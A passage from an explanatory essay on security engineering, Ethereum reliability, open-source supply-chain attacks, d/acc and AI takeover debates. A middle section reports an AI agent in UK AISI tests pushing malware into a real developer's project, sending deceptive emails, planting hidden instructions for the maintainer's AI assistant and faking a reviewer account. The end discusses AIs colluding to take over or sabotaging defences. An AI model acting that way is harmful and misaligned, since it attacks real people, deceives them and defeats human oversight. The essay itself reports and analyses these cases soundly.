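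Over four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 expected blocks were missing, and voting participation fell as low as 75%. Operators lost about 382 ether in rewards. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) ranks the day second for missing blocks since Ethereum adopted its present voting system. But participation stayed above two-thirds, so the chain continued to finalize blocks as designed, and most users noticed nothing.

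Having operators spread across different programs protected the network, but by a fairly narrow margin. Lighthouse had about 43% of the network in October, and the same fault there would have left only 57% voting. Prysm's developers found a setting that solved the problem, but they think their confusing announcement may have pushed operators towards Lighthouse. Its share may have passed 56% a week later. The network is safest if operators don't all choose the same program, but each has a good reason to choose the one with the best recent record, and nobody has the authority to tell them to spread out.

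Offchain Labs also describes an earlier accident, in May 2023, when votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and another program, Teku. Together they had enough of the stake that the chain twice stopped finalizing, and participation fell to about 31% at its lowest. Lighthouse kept working because it dropped those votes. Prysm's developers fixed the fault, but a later change let a similar one back in. A month on test networks did not reveal it because too few machines there had fallen behind.

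### Many eyes

Open-source projects rely on a similar hope, that many independent readers will notice what one programmer misses. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the late 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The best-known counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt connections.

OpenSSL let a visitor check that a connection was still working by sending a short message for the server to return. The visitor also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. Without breaking the encryption, an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

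One other developer had reviewed the change before OpenSSL accepted it. The flaw then remained in the public code for about two years, until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently in 2014. By then it affected roughly a sixth of the web's secure servers. Yet OpenSSL had about one full-time developer and received around $2,000 a year in donations, and hardly anyone else had a reason to read the code. The developers quickly published a fix, but each site had to install it and replace any keys that might have leaked.

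Raymond's claim is more plausible if "enough" means enough people actually searching for bugs. AI models can now do some of that searching, as they did in OpenBSD, but they don't help much if people run code that differs from the published code.

### A patient contributor

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over some control. He had told them he was struggling with his mental health. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted maintainer, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on many of the machines that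 accept remote logins.

Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the download package but not in the public source code, so a careful reader of the source would have missed them. The project assumed that the package matched the source and that someone who had done good work for two years was trustworthy. Jia Tan exploited the second assumption to gain the authority to break the first.

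Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. He told the Linux distributors, who withdrew the affected versions before most of their users had received them. Each distributor could return to an older version on its own, so the response needed no central authority. The discovery depended heavily on luck, because Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had been faster. There may be others like it that nobody has noticed.

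### Two accounts and a student

The XZ attacker needed more than two years, but in late July 2026 an AI agent tried a cruder version of the same approach within four days, during cyber tests that AISI later had to pause. AISI's investigation found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

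In the most serious case, described in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent was supposed to break into a simulated target. It found a domain in its test environment that also appeared in a real programmer's email address, and treated the programmer's open-source project as a route to the target. It created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and submitted a proposed change containing malicious software to the project. It also sent deceptive emails and left hidden instructions for the programmer's AI assistant.

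Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no role in the test, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. A second account, which the agent had also created, said it had reviewed the code and found it useful. Demir began to doubt himself, but then ran the code in isolation, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change.

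SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* reports that AISI warned against reading too much into the incident, because its own test design, which included switching off the agent's safeguards against hacking, had partly made the behaviour possible. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in AISI's technical paper that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how often AI agents will do this in ordinary use. It does show that an agent can invent a reviewer, which weakens any project that accepts a change because several strangers approve of it.

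Human attackers could already do this, as the accounts that pressed Collin suggest, but keeping up false identities for years takes a lot of work. An AI agent could run many at once and wait as long as necessary. Maintainers can't easily prove that a contributor is a real person, and Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI. His check worked anyway because it tested what the code did when it ran.

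## How decentralised defence projects try to build security in

Demir kept malicious software out of one project by running a proposed change and watching what it did. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive accelerationism, d/acc, aims to make that kind of protection routine in projects without a security department and in fields that have little to do with software.

### What d/acc asks for

Buterin first described the idea in November 2023 in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has mostly been good for people, but he wanted to speed up the kinds that protect people more than they help attackers. Buterin (2025) restated the idea in *d/acc*, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

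He explains it by describing what happens when each part is left out. If people decentralise technology and speed it up without favouring defence, no single group can easily seize everything, but where attack is easy there will sooner or later be a catastrophe, or a protector who never gives up power. If they favour defence but leave it to a central authority, that authority may be the source of the danger. His example is the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air. If they slow technology down to be safe, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

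The programme covers physical, biological, computer and information defence. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This applies Coral's method to politics by removing an assumption about who will hold power. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, most people do nothing special when the news breaks, because filters and ventilation already clean the air they breathe. About 60% put on a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if infected, and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to order these measures, but the filters must be installed beforehand.

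Buterin's vocabulary has kept changing. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he talks about "sanctuary technology", which is meant to provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

### A small core and a fenced edge

Buterin discussed the security side of this in his May 2026 essay on formal verification. In the post announcing the essay, quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he disagreed with people who think AI bug-finding will make secure code impossible. Some of them had concluded that defenders must now outspend attackers on AI, and others that programmers should stop publishing their source code. Either would be very bad for decentralised projects, which are often poor and usually depend on strangers being able to read their code. Buterin expects a difficult transition, after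 which defenders will do better than they ever have, because a program has a limited number of bugs and its makers can look for them first.

He expects software to split into two parts, an insecure edge that makes up most of it and a small secure core. AI will write the edge programs quickly and with many bugs, and each will run in a *sandbox*, which lets it reach only the files and connections it needs. The core will enforce the sandboxes, and developers will use the effort that AI saves them to check the core rather than add features to it. His candidates for the core are the operating system's kernel, Ethereum, some of the hardware, and the systems that control connected devices. If a sandboxed photo program has security flaws, an attacker can get the photos its user gave it, but not the user's bank details.

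DARPA's engineers protected their helicopter in much the same way, and Qubes works like this too. Buterin adds that the demand for new features, which weakens the core in most projects, is met at the edge instead.

Limiting what each component can access fails if people set the limits too loosely. On Ethereum, a user who wants to trade a token must first allow a smart contract to spend it, and many applications ask for an unlimited allowance so that the user doesn't have to approve every trade. If that contract has a bug, the user can lose every token of that kind, even if Ethereum itself works correctly, because Ethereum only enforces the limit the user set.

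This design is based on Vitalik Buterin's definition of security, reported by Shibu in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin offers new blueprint for crypto security*, as minimising "the divergence between the user's intent, and the actual behavior of the system". By this definition KelpDAO's bridge was insecure even though its contract did what its code specified, because the tokens' owners had not intended them to go to a thief. Buterin admits that nobody can eliminate this divergence completely. Even "send one ether to Bob" requires some way of identifying Bob, and the address on the screen may belong to an impostor.

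Buterin wants a system to act only when several expressions of a user's intention agree, the same remedy he recommends to programmers. A wallet can show a simulation of what a payment will do, ask a second person to sign, and enforce a daily limit. Suppose a wallet holds $10,000 and needs a second key for anything above $200 a day. Someone who steals the first key and goes unnoticed for three days can take $600. Buterin also wants small payments to be easy, so that people don't learn to click through warnings. He would let a language model guess what the user meant, as long as the system never relies on that guess alone.

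The checks have to differ from one another. Bybit had several signers, but they all read the same altered web page, so their approvals were in effect a single expression of intent.

### Proofs for Ethereum's own code

Buterin thinks formal verification is most useful when the goal is much simpler than the program. One example is a STARK, which lets a computer prove that it ran a program correctly, so that others can check a short proof instead of running the program again. The code is extremely complicated, but the requirement is only that if the checker accepts the claim that program P turned input x into output y, then either P did so or somebody has broken the hash function. Coral wanted this sort of safety story from Amber, with a single assumption stated as a fact. A project called ArkLib is trying to prove that a complete STARK system meets this requirement.

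Another project, evm-asm, is rewriting the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs Ethereum's smart contracts, in assembly language. Assembly language consists of the processor's own basic instructions, and code written in it is fast but almost unreadable. The developers therefore aim to prove that their code always gives the same result as a slow version written to be easy to read, so that people can inspect the slow version and run the fast one. Other groups are working on proofs for the voting system and for the languages used to write smart contracts.

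The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of this work, has also set security targets for systems that prove Ethereum's transactions correct. According to Value The Markets' *Ethereum Foundation Sets New Security Goals for zkEVMs*, the foundation wanted at least 100 bits of provable security by the middle of 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. An attacker who could make 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the rate at which the whole Bitcoin network computes hashes, would need about 40 years to make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts and about 11 billion years to make 2¹²⁸. The requirement that security be provable matters as much as the number of bits, because designers had often counted bits that depended on unproved conjectures, and in 2025 mathematicians refuted some of the boldest of these.

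Anyone can run the proof checker, but operators remain free to use unverified programs. The work could also turn into box-ticking if projects advertised how many theorems they had proved and left outsiders, like Kobeissi in Cryspen's case, to find out whether they had proved the ones that mattered.

### A survey and a rating

The foundation took a broader approach in May 2025 with its Trillion Dollar Security initiative, named for its goal that a company or government should feel safe keeping a trillion dollars in a single Ethereum application. The foundation first asked users and developers what worried them, and published a survey covering wallets, smart contracts, the companies that host Ethereum's computers, the voting system, the response to attacks, and governance. It then concentrated on wallets, particularly *blind signing*, in which users approve a transaction they can't read.

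That was a sensible choice, given how Bybit lost its money, and a good example of ordering work by which assumption is most likely to fail. But the foundation can only pay for work, publish standards and persuade. A wallet maker who ignores it loses nothing except perhaps some reputation. Programmes like this tend to end up as lists of completed projects, so a better measure of success would be how many people still sign things they can't read.

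L2BEAT, an independent research group, relies on reputation more directly. It rates *rollups*, networks that process transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum and send Ethereum the data it needs to settle disputes. The makers of most rollups could at first change anything. This power is useful in an emergency, but it also lets the makers, or a thief with their keys, take everything. L2BEAT puts each rollup at one of three stages, using a scheme adapted from one that Buterin proposed.

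| Stage | What users have to rely on |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly the operators, though anyone can reconstruct the accounts from the data on Ethereum |
| 1 | A working proof system, which a security council of at least eight people can override if three-quarters agree |
| 2 | The proof system, with the council limited to bugs that can be demonstrated on Ethereum itself, and at least 30 days for users to leave before other changes |

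Suppose a thief has an independent one-in-ten chance of gaining control of each of eight council members' keys. The chance that the thief gets the six keys needed is about one in 43,000. But if each member has a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the council will fail to act in about 4% of emergencies. Requiring six keys makes theft harder but rescue less reliable. Both figures assume independence, and a weakness that the members share, such as a single signing page, would make theft much more likely.

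L2BEAT can't force projects to change, but investors and journalists read its ratings, and Buterin announced in 2024 that he would stop publicly mentioning rollups below stage 1. Several large rollups then moved up, including Base, run by the exchange Coinbase, which reached stage 1 in 2025. Optimism had introduced its proof system in June 2024, but after reviewers found flaws in it that August, its developers temporarily took back control. They were probably right to do so, though a project that cared only about its rating would have been tempted to leave the faulty system running.

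L2BEAT's ratings measure how much power insiders have. L2BEAT does not claim that they measure code quality, so it is a mistake to treat stage 1 as a general seal of approval. Through 2025 the largest rollups all remained below stage 2, where nobody could quickly overrule a faulty proof system.

### Paying strangers to break things

A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* suggested that the merchant drone company put a copy of its system in a sandbox and pay people to break it. Mr Topaz would be easy to persuade, and the system would face a real optimizer. Blockchain projects do this routinely. In an audit contest, a project offers a fixed sum for flaws found within a few weeks. A flaw that only one person finds usually pays much more than one that fifty people find, so contestants have a reason to look where others might not. A *bug bounty* stays open indefinitely and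 pays according to the severity of the flaw.

Bug bounties can be large. In 2022 Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, paid $10 million for a report of one flaw, a few weeks after a thief used a different flaw to steal about $320 million. But if a contract holds $100 million and the bounty is $10 million, anyone who thinks they have a better than one-in-ten chance of keeping the money can expect to make more by stealing it. Bounties therefore mostly work on people who would rather be honest or who are afraid of prison.

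Another reader replied that bounties fail all the time, because companies refuse to pay for flaws that don't seem important to the person in charge. Someone without ordinary paranoia will dismiss a failure that looks harmless. A project can sometimes avoid this by letting a program decide whether to pay. In 2013 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd put coins where anyone could take them by presenting two different messages with the same SHA-1 hash, and somebody collected them in 2017, soon after researchers published the first such pair. Most flaws are harder for a program to recognise.

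Contests also cover only what the organisers put in scope. A contest on KelpDAO's contracts might not have covered how many verifiers the bridge used. And AI has made worthless reports so easy to write that curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in early 2026.

### Paying for upkeep

Contests pay people to find flaws, but someone also has to fix them and do routine maintenance between contests. The security failures in OpenSSL and XZ Utils show the danger of leaving that work almost unfunded. Buterin considers funding it a central problem for d/acc, because a project that avoids central control often gives up the usual ways of making money.

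One of Buterin's earlier answers was *quadratic funding*, which divides a donor's pool of money among projects according to how many people contribute to each and how much they give. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so a hundred people giving $1 each produce a score of 10,000, compared with 100 for one person giving $100. Buterin concedes that it becomes a popularity contest, in which projects that users see do well and the software libraries those projects depend on get nothing. It also rewards anyone who can pose as many people, which AI agents are making easier.

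His newer method, *deep funding*, asks jurors to compare how much two projects contributed to a third. People answer such local questions better than global ones. In a well-known study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000. The jurors' answers form a graph, and money passes along it from each project to those that contributed to it. If a wallet receives $100,000 and jurors credit 40% of its success to an encryption library, which owes a quarter of its own to a compression tool, the tool's maintainer gets $10,000 without campaigning for it. Jurors can judge only a small sample of the links, so anyone may submit an AI model to fill in the rest, and the method combines the models to best fit the jurors' answers. The sample must be unpredictable, because otherwise a model's owner could match the jurors on the sampled links and favour friends on the others.

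### Duties and damages

Another reader of the second dialogue, citing Schneier, suggested making software companies legally liable, so that more of them would have a financial reason to care about security. The European Union has moved in this direction with its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are already using was set to begin in September 2026.

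The Act has separate rules for an *open-source software steward*, an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use, as the Apache Software Foundation does. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report some flaws and incidents, but it can't be fined. Companies that sell products have heavier duties. They must check the open-source components they build in and tell the maintainers about any flaws they find.

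This puts most of the burden on those with the money, much like Buterin's proposed principle for AI that people who build things they don't control should have fewer obligations than people who keep control. But a steward has to be an organisation, so Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils alone and unpaid, would not have been one. The companies that used his program would have had to check it, though the law would not have required them to pay him. The steward's written policy is also the part most likely to become mere paperwork, as the Nimrod's safety case did, because it is easier to check that a document exists than that anyone follows it.

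Buterin would consider extending liability beyond the users, sellers and developers of an AI system to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a reason to secure their computers and laboratories against any kind of attack, without a regulator having to list measures in advance. But it would also punish the victims of a break-in, some of whom could not have prevented it, and a small hospital could hardly pay for a catastrophe.

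### Air, light and order forms

The difference between blocking a known attack and removing an assumption is particularly clear in biology. A vaccine works against particular pathogens, but an air filter removes particles whatever they carry. Far-ultraviolet lamps also don't target a particular pathogen. They use a wavelength that damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, and in test chambers they have inactivated most airborne bacteria. There is much less evidence about how many infections they prevent in occupied buildings, and they need ventilation because they produce some ozone.

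In 2025 Buterin estimated that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and thought this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would be just about enough, but a factor of 10 would not. The estimate also assumes that the measures are in place everywhere. The last column below shows what happens if each one is present on only half of the occasions when one person might infect another.

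| Measure | Reduction if universal | Reduction if present half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Testing and quarantine | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Stronger immune response | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 18 times | 2.9 times |

Cutting transmission by a factor of 2.9 would stop ordinary seasonal flu, but each measles case would still infect four to six others. The real reduction might be smaller, because places that lack one measure would probably lack others too. A town that refuses to install filters may well refuse to test, which is another common-cause failure. Nobody can enforce such measures on the whole world, but a school or an office can benefit from its own filters even if its neighbours have none. The measures can become a formality if an inspector records that a building has a filter but nobody replaces it.

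Monitoring can also look for threats that nobody has identified in advance. PCR, the usual laboratory test, multiplies genetic sequences that somebody already knows to look for. Sequencing everything in a sample of sewage or air makes it possible to notice any sequence that keeps becoming more common. Suppose a new virus accounts for one fragment in ten billion and doubles every three days. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a day will probably see none of it at first, but after 30 days it should see about 100 fragments a day. By then there would also be roughly a thousand times as many infections, so early warning depends on paying for a lot of sequencing.

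Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and refuse or investigate a match. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known harmful proteins, and that screening software missed many of them. The team worked entirely on computers and told the software's makers before publishing. Updated software caught most of the altered sequences, but not all.

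That fix was an example of penetrate and patch, and it will need repeating as design tools improve. Screening is still worth having because a few companies can apply it at a point that many attackers would have to pass. If companies check customers as well as sequences, they rely less on the list of dangerous sequences, since a company that sells only to laboratories it has verified has less need to guess what a stranger might order. But somebody has to decide which laboratories qualify, which conflicts with d/acc's aim of making biology open to everyone.

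### Who can say no

Coral would object that nobody in projects like these has a cofounder's authority to refuse features, delay the release and shrink the project's ambitions. She points out that OpenBSD does less than a tenth of what Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, does, because its developers could not check that much code.

Ethereum's developers have done all three without such a person. In September 2024 they split the Pectra upgrade in two because it had grown too large to test comfortably. After the failure on the Holesky test network, they set up another test network and tried Pectra there before activating it in May 2025. In April 2025 they dropped a new smart contract format from the following upgrade, after years of work, because people could not agree that it was worth the added complexity.

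An upgrade needs several independent teams to write it and operators to install it, so disagreement usually ends in no change. This makes refusal a fail-safe default. It is a cruder check than Coral's cofounder, because it blocks good changes as readily as bad ones. The process still relies on some leadership. Tim Beiko, who runs the developers' calls, had to judge that there was no agreement about the new format and announce that it was out. The process also governs only the core. Nobody could have stopped KelpDAO from relying on one verifier, so outside the core the design has to limit the damage from such choices.

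The reader of the second dialogue who had described the medical equipment company recommended another substitute, the company's method of immersing a trusted employee among experts. He or she warned that this stops working if every company does it at once, because the newcomers would end up talking to each other. Open projects have an advantage here because newcomers can read years of their public arguments about security. But these projects lack an employer's assurance that the person is loyal, and Jia Tan exploited that weakness.

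Another reader wanted competitions that would give people with the security mindset higher status, so that leaders would listen to them. A third doubted that winning would mean much, since the best competitive programmers are not necessarily the best to hire. The proposer replied that the competitions could differ from existing ones, but accepted that people who already have the skill would have to design and judge them. Audit contests have partly tested this idea. Their leading contestants do become well known and get hired, but they win by finding flaws. To reward the security mindset, a contest would have to pay for a redesign that eliminated a whole class of flaws, and judge it years later.

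Buterin has considered a way to slow AI worldwide if liability were not enough to make it safe. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets the hardware run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign a permit each week. The same permit would cover every machine, so that nobody could quietly exempt an army. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

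This is another fail-safe default, because the machines stop if the signatures stop arriving. But any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI, through malice or by losing its key, and together they would be a central authority of the kind d/acc tries to avoid. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now.

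### Against a superintelligence

Most of these defences assume an attacker only somewhat stronger than the defenders. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, with Scott Alexander and others, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which that assumption fails. In its worse ending, an American and a Chinese AI system, both pursuing goals their makers never intended, make a deal and merge into one system, which kills nearly everyone in 2030 with quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin replied in July, and Kokotajlo reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

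Buterin set aside how soon such an AI might arrive. He objected that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers but leaves everyone else about where they are today, even though it also has scientists curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in buildings. The defences need not be perfect, because an AI that already has a strong position might not risk it on an attack with a good chance of partly failing.

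He listed three conditions for this to work. Local authorities must run physical security without depending on the hostile AI, and the AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once or control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He expects developers with equally good tools to find all the bugs before they release a program. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have a loyal AI on their own device, so that someone facing a super-persuader has help from an analyst only slightly less intelligent.

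Kokotajlo's main answer was that nobody in his scenario has a loyal AI, because nobody has learned how to make one. The leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, added that the defensive technologies would come from the hostile AIs, which could fail to produce the important ones or produce poor versions. He thought even hundreds of companies might not help if they all trained their systems by similar methods on similar data. This is the common-cause problem that Knight and Leveson found among their students' programs.

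The researcher Tom Davidson suggested that a company could detect the sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for their own 50, and being suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle the matter. He said outside experts could already list reforms that OpenAI ought to make to prevent a concentration of power, and OpenAI's failure to adopt them has not convinced people that it is evil. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison unfair if the whole company was suspicious of its AI, because the company would then have far more influence than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior staff were worried.

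They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months might make little difference, because taking over the world would require building a great many physical things, which could take years. Finnveden expected that several hostile AIs would join forces and share the gains, while Davidson thought one of them might do better by betraying the rest to humans for a reward. Another commenter objected that people could neither enforce such a bargain nor check whether the AI was keeping it.

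Buterin wrote that defence should be more about armouring the sheep than hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo answered that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He added that even if France's power grid could resist hacking, France would still have to face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the reply, asked why nobody had already built a defensive AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were encouraging, if defensive AI always keeps up.

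Demski's objection applies more strongly to some defences than to others. A hostile AI can refuse to look for a proof, but it can't easily get a false one past the checker. In 2017, a reader of the second dialogue asked for defences like this, which work regardless of the attacker's intelligence. A filter is also fairly easy to test with a particle counter. A vaccine or a supposedly loyal AI adviser is much harder for people to check, and Buterin's answer to super-persuasion depends entirely on such an adviser.

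Kokotajlo agreed with several of Buterin's conclusions, including that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned is not the only path. He also agreed that more time would allow people to build more defences. He challenged Buterin to write a scenario, predicting that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the defensive tools and when. A reader, Shanzson, took up the challenge on Buterin's behalf in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.
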